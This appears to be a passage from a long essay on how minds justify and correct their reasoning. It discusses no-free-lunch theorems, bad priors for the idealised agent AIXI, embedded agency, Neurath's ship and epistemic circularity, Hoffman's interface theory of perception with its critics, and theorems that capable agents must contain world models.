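| Next two days | Correct predictions from "same" | Correct predictions from "opposite" |
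|---|---|---|
| On, on | 2 | 0 |
| On, off | 1 | 1 |
| Off, on | 0 | 2 |
| Off, off | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, both methods get one prediction right on average, as would any other method. The theorems extend this result to much larger problems. When every possible world counts equally, methods that do better in some worlds do worse in others by the same total amount.

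But people rarely have reason to start with a uniform prior, which gives every world the same probability. If the lamp has a 90 percent chance each day of staying as it was the day before, "same" gets 1.8 predictions right on average and "opposite" gets 0.2. Haggstrom (2013) agrees with critics who find such uniform priors untenable and the theorems of limited interest. The theorems show that a method can do better than guessing only if its assumptions suit the world, but some assumptions may still be better than others.

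### An ideal agent with a bad prior

Hutter designed AIXI, the ideal agent with unlimited computing power, so that it would not need separate assumptions for each problem. It considers every environment that a computer program could simulate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long gets a weight of 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand, and one that needs 20 bits gets about one in a million. AIXI revises these weights as it observes the world, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

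The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so someone still has to choose a language. For pure prediction, this choice matters less and less as the sequence gets longer. If translating one language into another takes 1,000 bits, changing languages makes the shortest program for any sequence at most about 1,000 bits longer. The limit on the number of mistakes a predictor will make rises by a similar amount, however long the sequence is.

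Leike and Hutter show that AIXI has no such guarantee when it acts, because it learns to predict the results of actions it takes but generally not of actions it never takes. Their obedient agent follows an arbitrary rule because it expects the world to punish it for breaking the rule, and it can therefore go on obeying forever. While it obeys, the punishing world and the rest of its prior give exactly the same predictions, so odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the punishing world will still be 100 to 1 after a million observations.

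They also constructed a prior that makes every action equally good for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Suppose an agent must press one of two buttons, only one of which gives a reward, and believes there is a 50% chance that the wires are crossed. Both buttons then have the same expected reward. Under this prior, every choice in the agent's life is like this, and the agent can't use what it learns about one set of wires to predict the next. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes another prior that stops AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limits on running time and program length, from taking any action.

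These priors are contrived. The prior with the crossed wires requires a language that has no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime, which Leike and Hutter call unnatural. But when they wrote, nobody had found a satisfactory way to define which languages are natural for this purpose. The choice of prior also affects a proposed measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, weighted by the prior. AIXI scores close to the minimum under some priors, and any computable way of acting scores close to the maximum under some prior.

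Extra exploration can reduce the problem. If the obedient agent broke its rule once and still received a reward, it could rule out the punishing world. A commenter on the LessWrong post *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid* proposed a long learning phase in which a human operator overrides the agent and makes it try various actions. But if the punishing world were real, the agent would lose everything after a single experiment. The operator therefore has to judge which experiments are safe, which depends on the operator's own prior.

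Critics of human reasoning can still say that the usual answer to the Linda problem is wrong, because it breaks the rules of probability whatever the person's prior. But those rules do not determine whether an agent should risk an action it has never tried. An agent can follow every rule of probability and decision theory and still act disastrously because of its prior.

### An ideal agent inside its world

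The definition of AIXI also places the agent outside the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* compares such an agent to Alexei, a video game player who sees the game only through a screen, affects it only through a controller, and can hold all of it in his head. It contrasts him with Emmy, who is playing real life. She is part of her world and smaller than it, so she cannot store a complete model of it, and events in the world can change how she thinks.

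AIXI can learn that an action leads to bad observations, but it cannot represent the possibility that something in the environment could alter the way it makes decisions. It also considers only computable environments, and because AIXI itself is not computable, it never considers a world that contains AIXI.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, studied an obvious repair they call joint AIXI, which tries to predict its own actions and its observations as one sequence. They proved that it can fail in a very simple environment that repeats each action back to the agent. For some sequences of actions, the probability that joint AIXI gives to the correct observations shrinks towards zero, although ordinary AIXI learns the pattern and a person would soon notice it. Joint AIXI fails because it also uses its own actions as evidence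 about which hypothesis is true, so unusual actions can mislead it about the environment.

The failure may never occur in practice, because the proof uses sequences of actions chosen to cause it, and joint AIXI might never choose them itself. Wyeth and Hutter also found a partial remedy for the original model, which leaves some probability for the sequence ending. Rescaling the probabilities of the possible next symbols to add up to 1 lets the model eventually learn any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. They left open whether this also works when the environment involves chance.

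Another approach gives the agent's hypotheses access to a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the device. The agent can then consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent, but the agent still needs unlimited computing power, so they are unsure how the agent would treat improvements to itself.

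*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to describe agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent's predictions converge on the truth if its hypotheses include the true universe, with the agent itself in it. The paper's design meets this condition while still covering every computable universe.

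These agents can also depart from standard game theory on what is rational. Suppose two identical copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma in which each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both betray. An agent that treats the other's choice as fixed will betray, since betraying earns more points whatever the other does. An agent that takes its own choice as evidence of what its copy will do can expect 3 points from cooperating and 1 from betraying, so it will cooperate. Philosophers call these approaches causal and evidential decision theory, respectively. Meulemans and colleagues argue that the evidential approach is the rational one for agents that are part of their world.

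The agents provably come close to acting optimally according to their own beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agents have never tried. The agents also start with a prior that favours universes with short programs, so someone still has to choose the programming language those programs are written in.

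## Correcting a mind from the inside

The fifth view of reasoning accepts that no mind can check its starting point from outside itself. It holds that a mind can still improve by testing each of its faculties and beliefs with the others and replacing those that fail.

### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people who revise their beliefs to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. They can never put it in dry dock and start again from the keel. They must replace each beam as soon as they remove it, and the rest of the ship keeps them afloat while they work.

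As Rabossi (2003) explains in *Some Notes on Neurath's Ship and Quine's Sailors*, Neurath was arguing with other philosophers in Vienna who wanted to build science on "protocol sentences", or basic reports of experience. Rudolf Carnap treated these reports as beyond revision. Neurath thought scientists could discard any sentence, including a report of what someone saw. An astronomer who records a new star, for example, may later decide it was a flaw in the lens.

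Archimedes said that he could move the world if he had a place to stand. Quine, who made Neurath's ship famous, answered that philosophers have no such place outside the beliefs they want to examine, in a passage quoted at the front of Verhaegh's *Working from Within*. Scientists have found that people get information about the world only through their senses, and Quine took this as a reason to rely on science, which organises information from the senses. As Verhaegh notes in *Boarding Neurath's Boat*, using science to justify trusting science is somewhat circular, but Quine did not mind. He still treated the finding as open to correction. If experiments had shown that telepathy works, he would have had to accept another source of knowledge.

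Neurath and Quine suggested that each belief might come up for revision at some time, though not all at once. Rabossi thinks this goes too far. Sailors can replace any plank, but they cannot change the principles that make ships float. He argues that people similarly depend on basic convictions that evolution gave them, such as the belief that the world contains ordinary objects like tables and sheep. This limits what people can stop believing, but it is less clear that it limits what they can examine. Sailors can still discover that they have misunderstood why ships float.

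Zovko and Renić (2024), in *Neurath's Ship Metaphor*, object that shipbuilders can replace planks one by one only in a dock. The corresponding worry for a mind is whether anything else can do a faculty's work while that faculty is being tested. Someone who doubts their eyes can check by touch. A person can also check a particular memory against a diary, but they cannot test memory as a whole without relying on it, because any test takes time and they must remember how it began to finish it.

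### Examined or exempt

Yudkowsky reaches a similar position by asking why he believes that the sun will rise tomorrow. It has risen on thousands of days, but that is a reason only if the future will resemble the past, and he believes it will because it always has. If he is allowed to stop at an assumption he cannot justify, it is hard to see why other people should not be allowed to stop at any assumption they like.

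His answer, in the Read the Sequences essay *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom*, depends on how a person treats an assumption they cannot do without. They can exempt it from examination, or they can keep examining it with everything they know, even though the examination relies on that same assumption. Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest theory that fits the facts, is one example. Someone who exempts it has nothing more to say about it. Otherwise, they can ask how well it has worked, whether probability theory supports it, and whether the universe looks like a place where it would work. If the answers are bad, they can change the principle and then re-examine everything with the new one.

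Yudkowsky examines his own brain in the same way. He doubts it on some subjects because it evolved for life on the savanna, not for mathematics. But like Quine, he thinks natural selection would have eliminated the very worst reasoners.

This reasoning is circular, and some circular reasoning is worthless. Yudkowsky imagines a sheet of paper with two sentences on it. One states that everything on the sheet is true, and the other that a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams. The sentences support each other, but nothing connects the ink with helium. If believing such a sheet were a way to learn, a person could discover the truth about the universe in their living room with the blinds drawn. He therefore requires a causal explanation of how the mind came to match the world. For eyesight, the explanation is that light bounces off a tiger and forms an image in the eye, and ancestors whose brains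 made nothing useful of such images tended to die.

A religious believer can tell a causal story too. If they trust the Bible because it is the word of God, and believe it is the word of God because the Bible says so, they can add that God gave them this faith. Yudkowsky replies that they should check the story against everything else they know. If the Bible had contained the periodic table centuries before chemistry, its account of its own origin would deserve consideration. He adds that people who lose their faith do so without first emptying their minds, by noticing while they still believe that nobody is answering their prayers.

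The essay *Circular Reasoning* objects that this reply disputes the believer's claims but mostly doesn't show how good and bad loops differ in structure. The objection is fair, and Yudkowsky leaves the distinction partly to common sense. Requiring a causal story rules out the sheet of paper, which has none, but a person who believes a false story can still meet the requirement.

### The crystal ball

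In *Epistemic Circularity*, the philosopher William Alston (1986) imagined someone who tries to show that perception is reliable by collecting perceptual beliefs, such as the belief that there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and finding that 97 percent of them are true. To check those beliefs, they have to look again, and a camera doesn't help because somebody has to look at the photographs. Alston called this kind of argument epistemically circular because nobody could accept its premises without already relying on perception. It is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, since its conclusion is not one of its premises.

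The same thing happens with less direct arguments. People learned that science makes successful predictions by looking to see what happened. Biologists learned about natural selection by observing animals and fossils, so the argument that selection gave us trustworthy eyes also relies on what people saw.

Alston called a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source. He found it plausible that perception, memory, introspection and reasoning are all basic, but said he had not established this. He had not ruled out that an argument from pure reason could show that the senses are reliable.

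Alston also thought that the circularity does less harm than it seems to. If a belief based on experience is justified as long as there is no good reason to doubt it, then the person at the window has justified premises and can reach a justified conclusion without first proving that their eyes work. They cannot defend the belief, then every premise of that defence, and continue until nothing is left undefended. Alston compared this to tying something down with a rope. We can tie down any belief as securely as we like, but we cannot also tie down the rope, the rope that holds that one, and so on.

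But a crystal-ball gazer can make the same argument. In a 1993 passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, Alston acknowledged that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its track record can show that it is. The gazer asks the ball what is outside, then asks it whether that answer was correct, and records another success. In Jonathan Vogel's everyday version, Roxanne's car has an accurate petrol gauge, but she has no evidence that it is accurate. Each time the gauge reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts the reading as correct. After many such readings, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Her conclusion is true, but it seems absurd to say that she has learned it this way.

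Requiring people to know that a source is reliable before they learn anything from it would rule out Roxanne's method, but it would also prevent anyone from learning anything. To check their first source, they would need another source, which they would also have to check beforehand.

### Checks that can fail

One problem with Roxanne's method is that the gauge would have passed even if it had been broken. Passing a check is evidence that a source is reliable only if a reliable source is more likely to pass than an unreliable one. Suppose someone thinks a source is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, and it then passes a check. With invented figures, their confidence should change as follows.

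| Check | Chance of passing if reliable | Chance of passing if unreliable | Confidence after it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a crystal ball whether it was right | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Looking at a room several times, where faulty eyes would err at random | 95% | 10% | About 90% |
| Looking at a room several times, where faulty eyes would make the same error each time | 95% | 95% | 50% |

The philosopher Alvin Goldman pointed out that people would notice if their eyesight were randomly unreliable, because it would give them many inconsistent beliefs. Consistent errors are harder to catch. Someone who had worn yellow lenses since birth would always see the same tint, and would need another kind of evidence to discover it, such as other people's descriptions or an instrument that measures light.

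Checks across several sources are still circular if we consider all of a person's faculties together, because the person uses those faculties to hear the descriptions and read the instrument. But a bad set of faculties is much less likely to pass many such checks than to pass one. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* makes a similar distinction about witnesses. Trusting a witness only because she says she is reliable is dogmatic. But a listener can use a long, detailed account to judge her critically, because a careless or dishonest witness would have had many chances to contradict herself.

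This reasoning gives even the believer's loop a little support. *Circular Reasoning* points out that the Bible might have described its author as an evil deceiver, in which case trusting it would have been a reason to stop trusting it. The Bible passes this test, which is weak evidence in its favour. But someone who becomes more confident in God because of the Bible, then more confident in the Bible because of God, and so on, is repeatedly counting evidence that should count only once.

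Most people who trust a crystal ball would soon find reasons to doubt it, because they also trust their senses. If the ball predicts sunshine and they get wet, they have evidence against it. They would have no reason to doubt it only if they trusted it over all other evidence.

### Trust without proof

Some philosophers argue that people are entitled to trust their basic faculties without any such evidence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bergmann defends a view, going back to Thomas Reid, that people know by common sense, without inference, that their faculties are reliable. Like Plantinga, Bergmann holds that a circular argument cannot restore trust in a source that someone already has reason to doubt. Where there is no such doubt, circularity need not be harmful. This distinction explains why the argument from perception is useless against a committed sceptic,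 but it doesn't explain what is wrong with Roxanne's argument, because she had no doubts about her gauge even though she didn't know whether it worked.

The philosopher Crispin Wright looks for a gap in the sceptic's reasoning. In his part of Wright and Davies's *On Epistemic Entitlement* (2004), he considers someone who measures a desk with a tape measure. The evidence this gives them about its length can be no stronger than their grounds for thinking the tape measure was accurate and they used it properly. Likewise, a test for whether they are dreaming can be no better than their grounds for thinking they did not dream the test. Wright concludes that they may be unable to get evidence that they are awake, but could still have a right to assume it. He calls this right an entitlement and applies it to "cornerstones", which are propositions that people must be warranted in accepting to claim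 warrant for any belief on a whole subject.

A crystal-ball gazer cannot easily claim to be entitled to trust the ball, since they could throw it away and still investigate the world, whereas someone who gave up perception, memory and reasoning could not investigate anything.

Wright himself raised a serious objection, the leaching problem. *Epistemic Entitlement and the Leaching Problem* (2016) describes it as the difficulty of seeing how secure knowledge could rest on less secure foundations. If I have two hands, then there is a material world, so I cannot consistently be more confident that I have hands than that the world exists. If I grant a 10 percent risk that it doesn't, my confidence that I have hands can be at most 90 percent. Moretti and Wright return to the problem in *Epistemic entitlement, epistemic risk and leaching* (2022). It arises because Wright admits that accepting a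 cornerstone is risky but still wants to keep ordinary claims to knowledge.

In a later, more practical defence, Alston argued that people cannot suspend all their beliefs, and that if they replaced their established ways of forming them, they would have no better proof that the new ways were reliable. Yudkowsky likewise asks what he could use to examine his brain other than the brain itself. These are good reasons to go on using our faculties, but a sceptic can accept them because they do not show that the faculties work. In *How damaging is epistemic circularity?*, Battaly sensibly argues that circularity does not prevent people from having justified beliefs, or even from being justified in believing that perception is reliable, but does prevent them from satisfactorily showing that it is.

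### A mind that learns nothing from failure

A mind can correct itself without proving that any of its faculties is reliable, provided they are good enough to expose one another's faults. Yudkowsky imagines creatures that do not meet this condition. They believe that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. Their predictions keep failing, but they see this as a reason to continue, because by their own rule a method that has always failed is likely to work next time.

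Laplace's rule, which gave 4/11 for the urn, can be reversed to show how this works. To find the chance that the sun will rise, such a mind takes the number of mornings when it failed to rise, adds one, and divides by the total number of mornings plus two. Suppose the mind has predicted darkness on 98 mornings and the sun has risen on all of them. It gives sunrise tomorrow a chance of 1/100. If it applies the same rule to its own method, which has failed 98 times and never succeeded, it gives the method a 99/100 chance of succeeding tomorrow. The two answers agree. After another sunrise, the mind will be slightly more confident that the sun won't rise and that its method will work.

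This reasoning doesn't break the laws of probability, because any rule that gives a probability for the next observation after every possible history defines a consistent prior. The mind has also examined its method, and the method passed. It can even tell a causal story in which reasoning this way killed most of its ancestors and will therefore soon start saving lives.

Consistency rules out some bad priors. For example, a mind cannot consistently prefer more complicated theories without end. If there are infinitely many theories but only finitely many at each level of complexity, their probabilities must eventually shrink towards zero to add up to 1. But many bad priors are still consistent, including the one about the sunrise.

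People make a similar mistake when they bet on red at roulette because black has come up five times in a row. They can correct it because the rest of their reasoning is ordinary. They can record a few hundred spins and see that red is no more common after a run of black. The creatures in Yudkowsky's example have no sound reasoning they could use to correct the faulty part. A creature that looked for food only where it had never found any might starve, but no one could argue it out of the habit.

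Given this example, defenders of self-correction cannot guarantee that self-examination brings a mind closer to the truth, because the result depends on where the mind started. Two minds can examine themselves honestly, pass their own tests, and still disagree about almost everything. Yudkowsky accepts this, and says that no argument could persuade a rock. He adds that natural selection produced human minds, so they are not a random sample of possible minds. This gives people good reason to expect that they can correct themselves. But they learned about natural selection by induction, so the creatures who reject induction would not accept this reason.

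### Truths that revision may not reach

A mind that corrects its mistakes well might still be unable to reach some truths, because it can adopt only ideas it can form. The philosopher Colin McGinn argued this in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). He called a mind cognitively closed to a theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to understand that theory. A monkey can grasp things that a rat cannot, and people can grasp things that a monkey cannot. Since human brains are also products of evolution, McGinn saw no reason to think that people can understand everything.

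McGinn's main example is how the brain produces consciousness. Introspection gives people access only to their experiences, and studying the brain gives them access only to neurons. He argued that neither could supply the concept that links the two. Physicists have formed concepts of many things they cannot perceive, such as quarks, but McGinn replied that they did so to explain physical observations. He argued that explaining physical observations of the brain will only require more physical concepts.

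Jerry Fodor had argued more generally in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any mind with a definite inborn structure is equipped to consider only some hypotheses. A mind with no such structure would avoid this limit but would have no way to choose among the countless hypotheses that fit its evidence.

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), Dennett argued that the comparison with animals overlooks language. Monkeys understand neither the questions about electrons nor the answers, so they are never puzzled by them, whereas people can ask about consciousness and free will. People can also understand an unlimited number of sentences, and Dennett asked why these should not include the ones that best express the answers. His argument works only if the answers can be put into a human language and if anyone who can follow each sentence can also understand the whole. The second condition may not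 hold, since readers of a mathematics textbook may follow each sentence and still not understand the whole.

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that humans can understand anything that can be understood. He starts from the fact that a fairly simple computer can run any program that any other computer can run, if it has enough time and memory. Deutsch takes brains to be universal computers in this sense, so he concludes that other minds could exceed ours only in speed and memory, which people can extend with tools. But a person who carried out every step of a much cleverer mind's program with pencil and paper might understand none of its thoughts. To understand them, the person would have to acquire the right ideas, and the universality of computers does not show that humans can always learn them.

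People disagree partly because they treat conceiving of an answer, finding it, and checking it as one ability, when a mind may lack any of the three.

McGinn and Fodor are mainly concerned with what a mind can conceive. But finding an answer can be impossible even when the problem is easy to understand. A lock with 20 dials, each showing ten digits, has 10²⁰ combinations, and someone who tried one every second would need about three trillion years to try them all. If somebody told them the right combination, they could check it in a moment. Other questions have answers that are hard to check. A chess player can ask whether White can force a win from the opening position, and may guess correctly, but nobody could confirm the guess by going through every line of play.

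Deutsch's argument from universal computation is strongest when applied to finding answers. Even there, time is a limit, and Alan Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Checking answers also has limits, including Löb's theorem, which restricts what a formal system can prove about itself. But people can often check what they could not have found. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any flat map, using a computer to work through more cases than a person could comfortably check by hand.

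A mind most needs the ability to check answers if it is to correct its mistakes, because a mind that can recognise a better answer can adopt it wherever it came from. The creatures who expect darkness every morning can understand the idea that the future resembles the past and work out that it implies the sun will rise. They go wrong when they check the idea, because they count each sunrise as a reason to reject it.

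## Whether selection and training favour accurate representation

A mind can correct its mistakes only if its faculties are accurate enough to reveal one another's errors. People who trust evolved minds think that natural selection made those minds accurate, at least about food, predators and places. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman argues instead that selection tunes perception to whatever helps an animal reproduce, and that the resulting perceptions almost never match the world as it is.

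### Perception as a desktop

Hoffman's interface theory of perception compares perception to a computer's desktop. A text file may appear as a blue rectangle in the corner of the screen, but the file itself is not blue, rectangular or in the corner. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits and lets people move or delete the file. According to the Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, the theory's defenders hold that space, time, objects, shape and colour are the wrong terms for describing reality.

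In one of Hoffman's simulations, robots searched a grid whose squares held from 0 to 10 drink cans. Each robot saw every square as either red or green, and its genes determined which numbers of cans looked red. Collecting from a square with 5 cans earned 10 points, and squares with more or fewer earned less, down to nothing for 0 or 10. After 500 generations, the robots saw one colour for 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans and the other for 2 to 8.

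The winning robots search well even though they cannot distinguish one can from nine. If every number of cans is equally common, squares of their better colour yield 6.6 points on average and squares of the other colour yield 0.5. A robot that saw 0 to 5 cans as one colour and 6 to 10 as the other would have more information about quantity but less about where to search, because its two colours would yield averages of 4.8 and 3.8 points.

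### What would make a perception false?

The philosopher Jonathan Cohen objects that nobody can call a perception false without first saying what it represents. Male jewel beetles, for example, try to mate with discarded beer bottles that are brown, glossy and dimpled, like a female's wing cases. The beetle's perception is false if it represents a suitable mate, but true if it represents a brown, glossy, dimpled surface. Similarly, the winning robots' colours are a poor guide to how many cans there are but a good guide to whether a square is worth searching. On Cohen's view, the two systems competing in the simulation were both accurate but represented different things.

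Leiter Reports' *More on whether evolution really selects for veridical perception* includes both Hoffman's reply and Cohen's answer. Hoffman says a perceptual system is accurate if the relations among its perceptions match relations in the world. He thinks researchers can test this without deciding what each perception represents, just as a logician can reject "p or q, therefore p" without knowing what p and q mean. He also denies that perception represents payoffs truly, because payoffs would not exist without the organism.

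Cohen answers that he also couldn't have a hand if he didn't exist, yet he can see his hand. He adds that even measuring information requires deciding which differences count. For example, the signal "one if by land, two if by sea" treats all sea routes alike. To measure how much a robot's colours reveal, someone must likewise decide whether 4 cans and 5 cans count as different.

Cohen is right that the simulation doesn't show that the robots perceive anything falsely, but this gives us only limited reason to trust perception. If human perception worked like the robots', people would be right about what was good for them and know little else. So however we define accuracy, it also matters which differences in the world a creature can detect.

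Like Plantinga's argument, Hoffman's theory casts doubt on its own supporting evidence and reasoning. Pendaran Roberts notes that Hoffman has suggested that selection may favour accurate mathematics. Roberts doubts that this exception is justified, because the argument that selection rewards payoffs rather than truth seems to apply to mathematical thinking too.

### What the Fitness-Beats-Truth theorem proves

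Hoffman and his co-authors also gave a mathematical argument. Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, in *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, describe a game in which two animals take turns choosing territories. Each animal knows how common each state of the world is, how likely each state is to produce each sensation, and what each state pays. The animals use this knowledge in different ways:

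- An animal with the "Truth" strategy finds the single most probable state behind each sensation. It then chooses the sensation whose most probable state pays best.
- An animal with the "Fitness-only" strategy averages the payoffs of all the states that could have produced each sensation, weighted by their probabilities. It then chooses the sensation with the highest average.

Their example has three foods and two sensations, which we can call A and B.

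| Food | How common | Payoff | Chance of producing A | Chance of producing B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/7 | 20 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 2 | 3/7 | 4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The most probable cause of A is food 2, and the most probable cause of B is food 3. The Truth animal chooses A, since food 2 has a higher payoff than food 3. But B has a one in five chance of being food 1, which brings its average payoff to 0.2 × 20 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.6 × 3 = 6.6. A's average payoff is only 5, so the Fitness-only animal chooses B.

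When the two strategies favour different options, the Fitness-only animal does better because, by definition, it chooses the option with the highest average payoff. Prakash and colleagues conclude that, across all possible payoffs and prior probabilities, Fitness-only drives Truth to extinction with a probability of at least (*n* − 3)/(*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of sensations. This minimum is one third for 4 sensations and 98 percent for 101.

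The exact figure is doubtful because the proof treats every pairing of the two strategies' choices as equally likely, although both choices depend on the same payoffs. If each sensation had only one possible cause, the strategies would always make the same choice, however many sensations there were.

A more serious problem is the definition of Truth. Both animals start with the same accurate probabilities, but the Truth animal ignores all but the most probable state. In the earlier snake example, it would put the chance of a snake at 2 percent, act as if there were no snake and stay where it is. The theorem shows that this is a bad way to use accurate information, but not that an animal is better off with inaccurate information.

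Prakash and colleagues say they described both strategies as drawing conclusions about the world only so that they could compare them. They don't think real perception works this way. Selection could give an animal a preference for B without giving it any knowledge of foods, and this would work as long as the payoffs stayed the same.

They argue that the theorem also covers changing payoffs, because both strategies face the same payoffs at any moment. But when payoffs change, the Fitness-only animal needs new averages. Suppose it has eaten so much of food 1 that more would be worth nothing. A's average payoff falls to about 3.5 and B's to 2.6, so the animal should switch to A. It can work this out if it knows how likely each food is, but not if it has only an inherited preference for B.

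### One perceptual system for many tasks

Most animals use what they perceive for more than one purpose. In *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) imagine a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty pools. If the frog only laid eggs, it could perceive very fresh and very salty pools as the same. But if it also eats larvae that thrive in fresh water, it needs to tell those pools apart.

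Hoffman could reply that the frog might see pools one way when hungry and another way when ready to lay eggs. Berke and colleagues doubt that human vision is this flexible. A stick looks much the same whether a person wants a weapon or firewood. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after someone has measured them. If perception doesn't change with a creature's goals, the same system has to serve all of them.

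They tested the consequences in simulations based on Hoffman's. Each simulated animal chose among resources numbered 1 to 11, and saw each as red or green. In each task, the payoff rose to a peak and then fell as the resource's number increased. The animal knew which task it faced and could choose either colour, but each resource looked the same in every task.

Each simulation began with 1,000 animals that assigned colours at random. In every generation, each animal made 100 choices, and those that earned more tended to leave more offspring. Offspring inherited their parent's colour assignments, but each of the 11 assignments had a 1 in 1,000 chance of changing. The researchers tested nine different numbers of tasks, running 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each. They called a system veridical, or truthful, if it kept the resources in order, with one colour for all the lower numbers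 and the other for all the higher ones.

| Number of possible tasks | Runs in which a veridical system became the most common |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | More than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

Only about 1 percent of the possible systems were veridical, so chance cannot explain the result. In most of the 8 percent of single-task runs in which the system kept the order, it did so because the best resources happened to lie near one end, and picking them out also kept the order.

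Selection can favour veridical perception even when an animal has only two tasks, if the tasks are different enough. Another set of simulations used pairs of tasks whose payoff curves overlapped by different amounts. When the curves were almost identical, a veridical system became the most common in about 10 percent of runs. This rose to 91 percent when the curves overlapped by about half, and to 100 percent when they overlapped by only about a tenth.

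Berke and colleagues conclude that people perceive the world as it is, but their simulations support a weaker conclusion. The successful simulated animals could tell low numbers from high ones, but with only two colours they couldn't distinguish 1 from 5. The result also requires similar resources to have similar payoffs, and the researchers say it would disappear if payoffs varied unpredictably. They also acknowledge that psychologists still dispute whether goals can change what people see.

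### Which distinctions selection keeps

Berke and colleagues gave no proof, but Dalla Riva (2026) supplied one for a broad class of cases in *Between Interface and Truth*. In Dalla Riva's model, an animal has a fixed perceptual system that assigns a percept (a perceptual state, such as seeing red) to each state of the world. The animal uses the percept to estimate the state's payoff on the task it faces. The best estimate is the average payoff of all the states that share the percept, weighted by how common each state is. The animal's error is the squared difference between this estimate and the true payoff, averaged over states and tasks.

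Dalla Riva proved that this error is zero exactly when, for each task the animal could face, states that share a percept have the same payoff. To avoid this error, the perceptual system therefore only has to distinguish states whose payoffs differ on at least one of those tasks.

The frog's pools can illustrate this. Suppose there are four equally common levels of salinity, and the frog lays eggs and feeds equally often.

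| Salinity | Payoff for egg-laying | Payoff for feeding |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0 | 1 |
| Low | 1 | 1 |
| High | 1 | 0 |
| Very high | 0 | 0 |

A frog that only lays eggs needs two percepts, one for the middle levels and one for the extremes. A frog that only feeds also needs two, one for the lower levels and one for the higher levels. A frog that does both needs four, because no two levels have the same pair of payoffs.

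If the frog has fewer than four percepts, it will make some errors. When a percept covers one level that yields 1 and another that yields 0, the best estimate is 0.5. That estimate is always off by 0.5, so its squared error is 0.25.

| Levels that share a percept | Error in egg-laying | Error in feeding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low with low; high with very high | 0.25 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Low with high; very low with very high | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
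| Any three levels; the fourth is separate | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| Very low with high; low with very high | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| High with very high; the others are separate | 0.125 | 0 | 0.0625 |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two percepts, the smallest possible average error is 0.125, and two systems achieve it. One keeps the levels in order, and the other is the kind of interface Hoffman describes. Which system does better depends on the relative importance of the tasks. If the frog feeds 60 percent of the time, the ordered system has an average error of 0.10 and the interface has 0.15. If it lays eggs 60 percent of the time, the figures are reversed. So even an animal with several tasks may evolve an interface if it has too few percepts to serve them all.

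Even a single need can create more than one task. The psychologist Barton Anderson, whom Dalla Riva quotes, pointed out that an animal has to keep the salt in its body at the right level. If too much salt and too little felt the same, the animal would know that something was wrong but not whether to seek salt or avoid it.

Dalla Riva's theorem describes the best perceptual system, but natural selection may not find it. In his model of evolution, where fitness falls in proportion to error, a population moves only towards the best system it can reach through the available mutations. The theorem itself does not depend on evolution, so it also applies to a neural network whose training gives it one fixed set of internal states for many tasks.

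### What capable agents must know

An agent that can distinguish the states of its world may still not know how its actions change them. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that it might not need to, because intelligent behaviour could come from reacting directly to the world without an internal model.

Two theorems limit this proposal. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved that an agent must have learned an approximate model of what causes what if it keeps making good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment. For example, an agent that had learned only that wet streets and rain go together would expect rain whenever someone hosed down the street.

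Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents that can reach many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If δ is 0.1, it must succeed at least 90 percent as often as an ideal agent would.

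Someone who sees what such an agent does for each goal can work out its model. Suppose that pulling a lever sometimes opens a door. A researcher tells the agent to pull the lever 100 times and get either more than *k* openings or at most *k*, and the agent has to commit to one of these with its first action. If it chooses "more than *k*" whenever *k* is below about 70, and "at most *k*" when *k* is above that, the lever probably opens the door about 70 percent of the time.

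If the true probability that an action leads from one state to another is *P*, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

For an event with a probability of one half and a δ of 0.1, the recovered probability is within about 24 percentage points of the true one when goals have up to 11 steps, 7.5 points when they have up to 101, and 2.4 points when they have up to 1,001. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have an accurate model, even if it often fails.

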